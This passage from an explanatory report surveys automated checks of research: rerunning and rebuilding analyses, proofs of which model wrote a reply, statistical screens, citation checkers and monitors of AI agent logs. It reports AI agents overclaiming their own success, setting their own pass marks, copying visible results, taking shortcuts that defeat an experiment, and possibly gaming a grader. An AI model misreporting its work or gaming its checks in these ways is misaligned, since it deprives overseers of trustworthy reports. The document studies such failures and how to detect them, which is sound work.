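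A paper failed if it broke any one of the integrity rules, so a high failure rate doesn't mean that most of the content was false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the individual verdicts and found very few signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. Typically, one paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine.

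The judge in *Into the Unknown* was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, that was also one of the agents under test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again with the same rules. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and their verdicts matched on 22. Both found the OpenAI agents' papers cleanest, so that result doesn't seem to depend on GPT-6 Astra favouring its own work, though the overall pass rate evidently depends on the judge.

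AI auditors also raise many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested whether one could tell if reported results followed from their code, using reruns to establish the right answers. The auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective cases and 19.8% of the correct ones. If 200 of 1,000 results were defective, an auditor with these rates would flag about 123 of them and 158 correct ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. It would also pass about 77 defective results, roughly one in nine of those it accepted.

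### Real numbers from the wrong run

An obvious automated test of an AI-written paper is whether each number in it appears somewhere in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from *Into the Unknown* by hand and found that this test hardly works. After they had set aside those that weren't results, 53 lacked support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files, but as something else:

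| What the paper reports | What the number is in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | The time one step took, 1.57 seconds |
| An average over three random seeds | The result for one seed |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting chosen before the experiment |

After adjustment for how the sample was chosen, about four in five unsupported numbers were of this kind. A check that searched the files for a matching value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Agents write thousands of numbers to their files, so coincidental matches are as easy to find as in the example of the 500 coefficients.

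Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares labels. It finds every entry that rounds to the number in the paper, then counts the words that each entry's label shares with the surrounding sentence or table headings. For example, the paper's "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 matches a file entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The checker then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten.

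Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were correct. But it certified only about 23% of all the results in the papers, and most of the others were also correct, so a missing certificate is no reason to accuse anyone of error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. On the part of the sample kept for comparing methods, the checker and Claude agreed in accepting 52 numbers, and 51 were correct. A team could accept the numbers that both methods accept without further checks and have people look at the rest.

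### Proving that a computation took place

A rerun requires the code, the data and often about as much computing as the original work. Alternatively, whoever runs a computation can attach a cryptographic proof that they ran it as stated, which others can check without repeating the work.

Anthropic's FlashProve, released on 2 November 2026, does this for language models. A user who pays for one model can't normally tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It then attaches a proof to each reply. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply, without access to the weights.

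The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second.

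A proof costs 72 times the normal amount, so it is poor value if the checker could run the model again. It makes more sense when the weights are secret, or when many people need to check the same reply. The prototype's restrictions also rule out most current uses. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only with models that activate only part of their network for each token, and requires the model to generate text without randomness.

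FlashProve shows which model wrote a reply, but not whether the reply is correct. If the model claims that 17 × 24 is 418, the proof will still be valid, even though the correct answer is 408. Similarly, if a reply states that a regression gave a coefficient of 0.12, the proof shows that the model wrote that sentence, but not that anyone ran the regression.

In principle, a similar proof could cover the regression itself while keeping the data secret, which would help with papers like the 24 in Xu and Yang's sample whose data were restricted. But the proof would be valid even if somebody had invented the data or forgotten to remove the 999s.

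### The price of making reruns routine

In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that journals rerun the analysis in every computational paper at submission. One AI agent would read the results in the paper, and a second would run the code and compare its output with those results. A third would look for coding errors and irregular data, and a fourth would test whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the method. Each part of the analysis would receive a green, amber or red badge.

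The US National Science Foundation would run the pilot, which would cost $10 million over three years. It would process 2,500 papers in the first year and reach 15,000 by the third. If 15,000 is the total, the cost is about $670 per paper, including software development. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI agent can write a paper for $9, but the cost of each additional check should fall sharply once the system exists. Xu and Yang's pipeline needs only minutes per paper.

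Brodeur and Barbarioli support their case partly with famous psychology findings that failed when other researchers collected new data. Rerunning the original code on the original data would not have exposed those failures, because it could have reproduced the original numbers. The proposed agents that look for errors and fragile results might have caught some of them, but Brodeur and Barbarioli don't estimate how often the agents would be right.

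The proposal would have US science agencies require the badges for grants from the third year, so a researcher could lose funding because of a false reject. An auditor that flags a fifth of correct results, like the one in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, would be far too unreliable for this use unless a person reviewed every red badge.

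## Rebuilding a result from its description or with new data

A rebuild can expose coding mistakes that a rerun would repeat, because an AI agent writes new code for the analysis without seeing the original. If the new program produces the published number, a coding mistake in either program becomes much less likely.

Two programs can still produce the same wrong result, for example if neither the original programmer nor the agent removes the 999s that stand for missing answers.

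### How a rebuild works

The procedure below follows a pipeline that Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*:

1. *Extract the claim and the method.* A language model reads the paper and describes the data, the variables and the statistical model, leaving out every result.
2. *Hide the published answer.* The pipeline copies each results table and blanks out the numbers.
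3. *Write and run new code.* The agent fills in the blank tables, using only the description and the data. Several independent runs show how much the answer varies.
4. *Compare.* An ordinary program checks each new number against the original, within a tolerance set in advance.
5. *Diagnose.* A person or another model traces each disagreement to its source.

The second step is essential because, in early versions of the pipeline, agents that could see the results often copied them. Kohler and colleagues therefore also searched the agents' logs for forbidden files and their code for results typed in as plain numbers.

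Agents make different choices each time they run, so a single run is weak evidence about any one number. When two agents analysed 20 papers three times each, the accuracy grades of more than 80% of the tables varied by no more than one letter between runs, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly.

Kohler and colleagues tested the pipeline on 48 papers in economics and political science. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, 78% to 91% of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the original. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs. With the best combination, more than 80% of the rebuilt coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval. That share leaves out coefficients the agent never produced, and counting them as failures would reduce it to roughly two-thirds.

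The confidence interval is also a generous tolerance. If the original estimate is 12 with a standard error of 3, any rebuilt value between about 6 and 18 counts as a match. The interval allows for random variation between samples, but a rebuild uses the same sample, so the same analysis should give 12 again.

### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose a rebuild of the road study finds that households near a paved road earn 8% more, instead of the published 12%. The difference could have any of these causes:

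| Cause | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The original is wrong | The original code left in the 999s | Adding the 999s to the new analysis brings back the 12% |
| The description is incomplete | The researchers dropped households without a working adult but didn't say so | Dropping those households brings back the 12% |
| The agent is wrong | The agent matched households to the wrong villages | Reading the new code shows the mistake |
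| Both choices are defensible | One analysis used household income and the other used income per person | Each choice gives its own number every time |

A program can't tell a mistake in the original analysis from a sensible choice left out of the paper, because in both cases one change to the new analysis restores the published number. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which it was.

For the 48 papers, a language model compared the original code with the agents' code and assigned a cause to each difference. The most common cause was that the paper described its own code incompletely or wrongly. Mistakes by the agents came second, and the strongest agents made far fewer of them. In one paper, the data coded Democrats as 200, but this was missing from the text. One agent assumed the code was 100, while another guessed 200 and came closer to the published results. So the same gap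 in a paper may cause an error with one agent and go unnoticed with another.

These counts don't measure how often published findings are wrong. People had already rerun the original code successfully for all 48 papers, and the diagnosis treated that code as correct. The diagnosis also depended on having the code. If the code is lost, a checker can test possible explanations, as in the table, but may never learn which one is right.

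### Results for 180 social science studies

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested rebuilding on a larger scale in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, a dataset and the full paper for each of 180 studies, and had it analyse each study in five separate runs. The model could see the published results, but the researchers instructed it not to copy them.

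To compare studies with different units, Holtdirk and colleagues converted each result to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 105 on a test, another averages 100 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. The researchers averaged d over the five runs and counted the original effect as recovered if this average was within 0.05 of the original d.

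Claude produced no usable estimate for 11 studies. It recovered the effect in 24% of the other 169, came within 0.20 of it in 50%, and reached the same conclusion as the original study in 80%. GPT-5.5 recovered 34% of effects and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, recovered 31%. An earlier version covered only 76 studies, so older figures differ.

The 24% combines checks on original data with checks on new data. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so Claude analysed data that other researchers had collected later to replicate the finding. A tolerance of 0.05 is far too strict for new data, because two studies that measure the same true effect, each on two groups of 100 people, will produce estimates within 0.05 of each other only about 20% of the time.

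Human analysts had also reanalysed 82 of the studies, and the original data were available for most of these:

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

These figures imply that Claude recovered only about 9% of effects in the other 87 studies and reached the same conclusion in about two-thirds of those studies. The 40% figure is therefore a better guide than the 24% figure to how well Claude rebuilds a result from its original data.

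The table doesn't show that Claude was the better analyst, because the human analysts could choose any defensible method, whereas Claude was instructed to follow the methods section. Also, every original study supported its claim, so a program that ignored the data and always answered "supported" would score 100% for agreement on conclusions.

Averaging the runs can also hide a disagreement. If three runs give an effect of 0.3 and two give 0.8, the average is 0.5, a value that none of the runs produced. A checker should look at all five results before relying on their average.

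### Memory, anchoring or an obvious analysis

Across the 82 studies, Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human analysts' averages. If Claude were just analysing the data well, one might expect it to agree with other independent analysts about as much as with the original researchers. Perhaps it remembered the published results from its training, or saw them in the paper and anchored on them, favouring analyses that came out close.

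Claude still recovered 24% of the effects when Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, and 22% when it had only the abstract. Most of the description therefore made almost no difference in this experiment, although a rebuild is supposed to test whether the description leads to the result.

The second finding is evidence against anchoring. If the recovery rate had depended on Claude seeing the results tables, it should have fallen sharply when Claude had only the abstract. Some abstracts state the main result, but few give enough detail to calculate d.

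Memory is harder to rule out, because it would help a model with or without the paper. When Holtdirk and colleagues asked about the studies without providing the data, Claude identified 14 of the 180 papers as familiar, and none of the effect sizes it gave were within 0.20 of the published ones. But a model that can't recall a famous study's effect size may still recall which variables the study used. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from before their models' training cutoff with five from after it and found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to detect a moderate difference.

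A more innocent explanation fits both findings. A short claim and a tidy dataset often suggest one obvious analysis, which the original researchers probably ran too. Claude would then find that analysis with or without the methods section, while people free to choose would depart from it more often. Holtdirk and colleagues also suggest the claim and the structure of the data guided the model.

The correlation of 0.11 may also exaggerate the disagreement with the human analysts. The paper's regression slopes imply that the human averages varied nearly five times as much from study to study as Claude's did. A few extreme human estimates could account for much of that spread and pull the correlation down.

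If this explanation is right, the method is good at finding published numbers that the obvious analysis doesn't produce, but less likely to reveal that another reasonable analysis gives a different answer. Asking for scepticism made little difference. Claude reached the original conclusion in 77% of studies when told to be sceptical and 82% when told to be supportive. To learn how fragile a result is, a checker should assign different analyses to different runs and hide the published numbers from all of them.

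### Rebuilding machine-learning experiments

Many machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an agent can repeat the experiment as well as the analysis. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether agents could do this for 20 conference papers without the authors' code. A language model graded the attempts against detailed rubrics that the papers' authors helped write.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 papers from a 2025 conference, to measure how much missing code matters. An agent had to reproduce one published number from each paper within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and 15% when it also had to write the code. The researchers did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini because of their cost, so the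 strongest current models would probably do better.

The agents judged their own success poorly. They claimed to have reproduced the result in 128 of the 400 runs, but an AI auditor that examined their logs and output confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, while another claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. The auditor's verdicts on success agreed fairly well with those of people who graded the same runs, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

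In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the method faithfully but missed the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent or ordinary random variation was responsible, because nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same computers. In 63 runs, the failure was more avoidable: the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the new component against a reported figure before spending computing time on it. The runs cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed success.

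*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports a much higher success rate. With its tool, Paper-replication, an agent lists a paper's claims as "targets", decides how to judge each one and then rebuilds the results. Software checks that every result comes from a recorded run and that the agent hasn't copied a figure from the paper. In three runs on each of four papers, GPT-5.4 matched all 158 of its targets.

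That perfect score depends on targets and pass marks that the agent chose. For one paper, it listed eight targets in two runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis also checked 39 numerical results against fixed thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the papers, and 37 passed. One of the two that failed had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, but the agent's own rule had counted it as a match. The list of targets is the specification for a rebuild, so someone other than the agent should write it, or at least approve it before the work starts.

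Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) also automated the grading of their Replica tasks, described in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Each of the 310 tasks removes one figure from a paper and gives an agent an hour to recreate the experiment behind it, often on a smaller scale. One language model writes a marking scheme without seeing the figure, and another uses the scheme to grade the agent's code, figure and record of work.

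Such a grader can catch shortcuts that the figure alone would not reveal. One task tested whether a game-playing agent's learned skills would help it with new tasks. In its best attempt, Claude supplied a ready-made set of skills, including ones that solved the new tasks, so the experiment no longer tested learning.

To see how far to trust the grader, Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank some of the same attempts. They report the agreement as rank correlations, which convert into the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order:

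| Judges compared | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| The AI grader with itself | 83% |
| Two human experts | 65% |
| The AI grader and human experts | 60% |
| Random guessing | 50% |

Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which this grader and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks is probably higher. Even so, the grader's repeated grades were much closer to each other than to the experts' grades, and repeating the grading would not close that gap.

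They also used the grades to train an agent called Faraday, which scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside its training. Part of that lead could come from learning what this particular grader scores highly. Experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but only where the grader had already given it a large advantage.

Replica's grades measure how well an agent repeated an experiment, not whether the paper was right. The grader sees the published figure and gives marks for results that resemble it, so an agent that correctly repeated a flawed experiment could lose marks because its result differed. A team that wants to find bad papers needs a test set in which some claims are known to have failed.

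### When the check needs new data

Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) built such a test set, *ReplicatorBench*, from 39 social science studies that human teams had repeated with new data. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Twenty of the 39 succeeded, so an agent that always predicted success would be right only 51% of the time.

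GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team in 77% of the studies. OpenAI's o3 did so in 67%, and GPT-5-mini in 49%, which is no better than guessing. Because there were only 39 studies, GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 87%. The agents also received the new data and the analysis code, which helped them considerably. Without the code, GPT-5 agreed with the human team less often. Developers have since released much stronger models.

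Finding new data was much harder than analysing them. Suitable data existed on the web for 19 of the studies. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 63% of these studies, but every required source for only 16%. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the correct data for the later steps, so the 77% doesn't reflect these failures. An agent working alone would often have had no suitable data to analyse.

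Running the analysis successfully didn't guarantee the right verdict. Agents often translated the analysis code into Python, which avoided installation problems and made the code more likely to run. But some translations changed the calculation, and the agent then based its conclusion on the wrong numbers.

Even a flawless replication can give the wrong answer about a claim. Suppose a study is large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time and uses the usual 5% threshold for significance. If there is no effect, it will still produce a significant result in the original direction 2.5% of the time. If 100 claims were tested this way and half were true, about 59 replications would fail, including 10 of true claims. One failed replication is therefore a good reason to doubt a claim but doesn't refute it. An agent that matches a human team's verdict hasn't necessarily found the truth either,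 since the team's result could also be wrong by chance.

### Participants, laboratories and time

The other studies in ReplicatorBench were experiments for which the human teams had to collect new data. An agent can write the questionnaire, calculate the required sample size and analyse the answers within minutes, but somebody still has to recruit the participants and obtain their consent. Automating the analysis therefore removes only a small part of the work in such studies.

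Robots can do some laboratory work, so an automated laboratory like the A-Lab could in principle follow the recipe in a published paper. Like an agent rebuilding an analysis, it might lack necessary details, because a recipe may leave out how finely to grind a powder or how quickly to cool it. If the product seems to differ from the published one, the error could be in the original claim, the recipe, the robot's work or the software that interprets the measurements.

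Some experiments take a long time however much of the work is automated. If a trial followed patients for five years after an operation, a replication must also follow its patients for five years. Recruiting at 50 hospitals instead of one would fill the trial sooner but wouldn't shorten the follow-up.

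## Screening for anomalies

An anomaly screen flags things that should not occur, such as an average that no set of answers could produce, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, or an AI agent that deletes its own log. It doesn't require a specification of the particular work or a rerun. Checking a study's published tables for impossible numbers takes seconds, while replicating the study can take years. Somebody has to investigate each flag, so a screen is only worth using if enough of its flags are right.

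### Averages that cannot exist

Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale of 1 to 5, and a paper reports an average answer of 3.48. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the average can't be 3.48. Either the average or the number of people is wrong.

Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised this test and called it GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". For an average M, reported to D decimal places, of N whole-number answers:

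1. The average before rounding was at least M − 0.5 × 10^−D and less than M + 0.5 × 10^−D.
2. Multiplying both limits by N gives the range of possible totals.
3. If no whole number lies in that range, the average is impossible.

If 20 people give whole-number answers, their average can't be 3.48, because the total would have to be at least 69.5 and less than 69.7. The range of possible totals widens as the sample grows. For averages reported to two decimal places, the range always contains a whole number when there are 100 people or more, so every average passes this check. A related test, GRIMMER, checks standard deviations.

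The arithmetic is certain, but a checker can easily apply it to the wrong kind of data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic judged several averages impossible, assuming that each participant had given one rating. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which puts the possible averages closer together and made some of the reported ones possible. In the example above, if each of the 20 people had answered three questions, the 60 answers could add up to 209, which gives an average of 3.48.

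The rounding method can also affect the result. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 had average scores of 5.67 and 5.77. Totals of 227 and 231 would give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Both averages therefore fail the test, but dropping the last digit instead of rounding would produce both. The article was later retracted after concerns about its data and p-values, so this test was not the only evidence against it.

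### P-values that don't match

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists often report it beside the numbers that determine it, as in "t(28) = 2.20, p = .02". Here 2.20 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. These values give a p-value of about .036, not the reported .02.

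The program statcheck finds the results of statistical tests in a paper and recalculates their p-values. It allows for rounding, so a test statistic reported as 2.20 could be anything from 2.195 to 2.205. In this example, statcheck would flag a reported p-value of .02 as an inconsistency. It would flag .06 as a gross inconsistency, because the recalculated p-value is below .05, the usual threshold for significance. In eight psychology journals, about half of the articles with results statcheck could read contained at least one inconsistency, and 12.9% contained a gross one.

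The developers' own evaluation, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), reports that statcheck flagged 85.3% to 100% of the true inconsistencies and passed 96.0% to 100% of the consistent results, depending on the settings. However, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reports that only 34 of the 60 flags produced by the default settings were correct. Under a stricter definition of an error, 52 were correct. That definition also counts printing "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero.

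These figures also cover only the results that statcheck could read, 685 of 1,120 (61%). *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) recommends not using it at all. The program skips a result if the author writes a semicolon instead of a comma, and it mistakes R², a measure of how well a model fits, for a different statistic. Böschen has written a rival extraction tool and tested statcheck on made-up lines of text, which don't show how often these problems occur in real papers. But the developers' own figures also show that statcheck misses many results. It can still be useful if nobody treats skipped results as correct.

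Some flags are wrong because the researcher used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value, or adjusted the p-value for multiple tests. Even a correct flag doesn't show which number is wrong. *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* points out that the mistake may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom instead of the p-value.

Pleunes used language models to read the papers for both tests and an ordinary program to do the arithmetic. This worked well for p-values. The new tool found 805 of 869 results in 40 papers for about two cents per paper, and 53 of its 64 flags were right. The comparison with statcheck is a little unfair because Pleunes left out eight papers whose tables were missing from the files.

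The automated GRIM test did badly. In 30 papers with suitable data, Brown and Heathers had marked 61 averages as inconsistent in their own notes. The test found only 20 of these and flagged 84 others, though some of those flags may have been right because the notes were incomplete. GRIM is harder to automate than a check of t-tests, whose numbers are reported together, because an average, its sample size and the type of scale may be pages apart. GPT-4o, the model used, also often applied the test to averages that didn't come from whole numbers. Newer models would probably do better.

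Both tests are best at catching copying mistakes and invented numbers. An AI agent whose code prints its tables directly should make few copying mistakes. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers were real output in the wrong place, and an average from the wrong experiment passes GRIM as easily as one from the right experiment.

### Learning what normal looks like

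Most errors are unusual without being impossible. *Outlier detection* looks for them by comparing each item with others:

1. Choose the features to compare, such as people's ages and incomes in a survey, or the order in which an AI agent uses its tools.
2. Learn what normal items look like, preferably from examples that somebody has checked.
3. Set a threshold for how far an item may be from normal.
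4. Send the items beyond it to a person.

A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the average. In the earlier survey example, the recorded incomes were 20, 30, 40 and 999, where 999 meant "no answer". The 999 inflates the standard deviation to 485, so it is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average of 272 and the rule doesn't flag it. The median is much harder to distort. Here it is 35, and the median distance from it is 10, so the 999 is 96 times as far from the median as a typical value.

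The choice of features matters just as much, because a screen that examines one column at a time will miss values that are wrong only in combination. A survey may contain many four-year-olds and many people who earn 30,000 dollars, but a four-year-old with that income is almost certainly a mistake.

The same method works on results. If an AI agent runs 200 versions of an experiment and 199 of them score between 70% and 80%, somebody should look at the one that scored 99%, because the test answers may have leaked into its training data.

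### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are wrong, and a screen flags 90% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 wrong items and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 15% of these 585 flags are right, and this share is the screen's *precision*. Its *recall*, the share of wrong items that it flags, is 90%.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The table shows this trade-off for the screen, assuming that the scores of correct and wrong items follow two bell curves of the same width and that a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged item.

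| Correct items flagged | Errors found, out of 100 | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% | 181 hours |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 98 hours |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% | 29 hours |
| 0.1% | 43 | 10 | 81% | 9 hours |

At the 5% setting, each error takes an average of about an hour of reading to find, but the last few take much longer. Moving from the 1% to the 5% setting finds 17 more errors for 69 more hours of reading, or about four hours each. Moving on to 10% finds five more, at nearly 17 hours each. A team should lower the threshold only while the harm from missing the next error would outweigh the time needed to find it.

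Low precision is sometimes acceptable. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI-generated solutions to hard problems, where valid ones are rare. Its method rejects as many invalid solutions as it can while limiting the share of valid ones it loses. Suppose ten of 10,000 proposed solutions are valid, and a screen keeps nine of them while rejecting 95% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the remaining solutions are valid, but experts have only about 509 to read instead of 10,000.

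*PremiseCheck* (2026) checks factual claims in peer reviews, where errors have a low base rate. In one collection, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments ranked most suspicious, so about 10% to 14% of these flags were correct. Reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper would find an error for 40% of the papers whose reviews contained one.

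GPT-5.5, asked for an overall judgment of each comment, ranked the whole collection about as well. But among the 5% it rated most suspicious, it did little better than chance. A team with time to read only a few flagged items should test a screen on the items it ranks as most suspicious, since a good overall score may come from sorting items that nobody will read.

### Language models that look for errors in papers

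In May 2025, language models were poor at finding errors in scientific papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) tested them on 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Its true precision may be higher, because every flag that didn't match one of the 91 errors counted as false, even if it pointed to a real but unrecorded mistake.

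Seven months later, *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results with GPT-5. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and a second tried to remove false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 flags in 60 published AI papers and judged 263 correct, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in other papers.

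The checker's high precision partly reflects how common mistakes are. In a sample of 2,500 papers, it found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, most of them minor. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, so an editor can't use the presence of a flag to decide which papers need attention. A rating of how serious each mistake is would be more useful. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially serious, people rated 86 that way, and they agreed on 62.

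A yes-or-no verdict from a weaker model can be just as useless, because the model may flag almost every article. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one model with downloadable weights reported "clear errors" in nearly every article, and another did so in over 90% of articles in six of the eight journals tested. Manual checks found that some of these claims were wrong and others concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point.

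More computing improves recall. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 of the mathematical errors from Son and colleagues' collection. A single request to the model found 16. Google's tool found 26 with the same model by dividing each paper into parts and using more computing on the difficult ones.

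Jayaram and colleagues explain that running a model repeatedly would be a poor substitute. If each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of including the critical error, ten runs give a person about 100 issues to read. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that the error isn't among them.

They don't report the tool's precision on the 29 errors. Authors tried an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences. Of those who answered a survey, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual, and 12% and 35%, respectively, said it had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer.

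For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them, the most of any system, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers tried several outcomes and published the best. Omissions were hard for the systems to detect because the remaining text looked normal.

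GPT-5.5 reviewed the ten papers for about 30 cents each but made 512 comments. At five minutes per comment, reading them would take more than four hours per paper. Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes two systems that list only the five to ten most important problems. These systems find fewer planted errors, but an editor may prefer them because their lists are much shorter.

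*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms using clean copies of 15 papers in each of two fields. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. But judges rejected 30% of the flags about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. In Bianchi and colleagues' test, however, the checker found mathematical mistakes more reliably than any other type. Models may be fairly good at finding mathematical errors but also prone to reporting them where there are none.

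A person can deal with such flags faster if the model has to supply evidence. In one of Jayaram and colleagues' examples, the model accepted a false mathematical claim when given the single request, while the full tool constructed a counterexample. Checking a counterexample usually takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

### Invented references

Invented references should be easy to find, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) divides the check into extracting a paper's references, identifying the parts of each one, such as the title and authors, and looking for a match among real publications. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses a language model to identify the parts and then searches an index of more than 200 million papers.

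Invented references are still rare but becoming more common. *Hallucination Detector* cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023, rising to one in 277 in early 2026. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The analysis found over 100 invented references in at least 53 papers, all of which had passed peer review.

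At these rates, even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. The biomedical papers had about 39 references each, so a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references will flag at least one in 32% of papers with no invented references. Among 10,000 papers, that is about 3,200 wrongly flagged papers, compared with 36 that contain an invented reference. These errors are quick to resolve, because a person can often find the cited paper by searching for its title. At one minute each, checking 3,900 wrongly flagged references would take 65 hours.

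In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers and found that they misread references, relied on incomplete records and databases, and gave inconsistent results. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends having a person look at every reference that fails instead of rejecting any automatically.

A language model may invent subtle details in references, such as expanding an author's initial into a guessed first name or attaching a real paper's identification number to a different title. A strict comparison catches these changes but also flags real references with spelling mistakes, while a lenient one passes both. Even a reference that matches perfectly may not support the sentence that cites it, and somebody has to read the cited paper to find out.

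### Watching AI agents at work

An AI agent's log can reveal a problem before the agent has finished. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis, describes the usual way to find anomalies. A program divides the log into sessions, turns each session into numbers or text it can compare, and calculates how unusual the session is. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the agent's calls to outside tools, including their order, inputs and outputs, so it also works when the agent's reasoning is unavailable.

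Speed matters if the aim is to stop an agent before it does damage. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small model that checks an agent's plan in 32 milliseconds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.88 and 0.94. Language models used as judges reached 0.95 but took more than half a second. Older statistical methods were fast but couldn't detect steps that made no sense for the task.

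These scores come from artificial test sets and may not carry over to real use. Suppose half of the runs in a test set are faulty, and a detector has 90% precision and 90% recall. It therefore flags 10% of the normal runs. If only 1% of real runs are faulty, the same detector's precision falls to about 8%.

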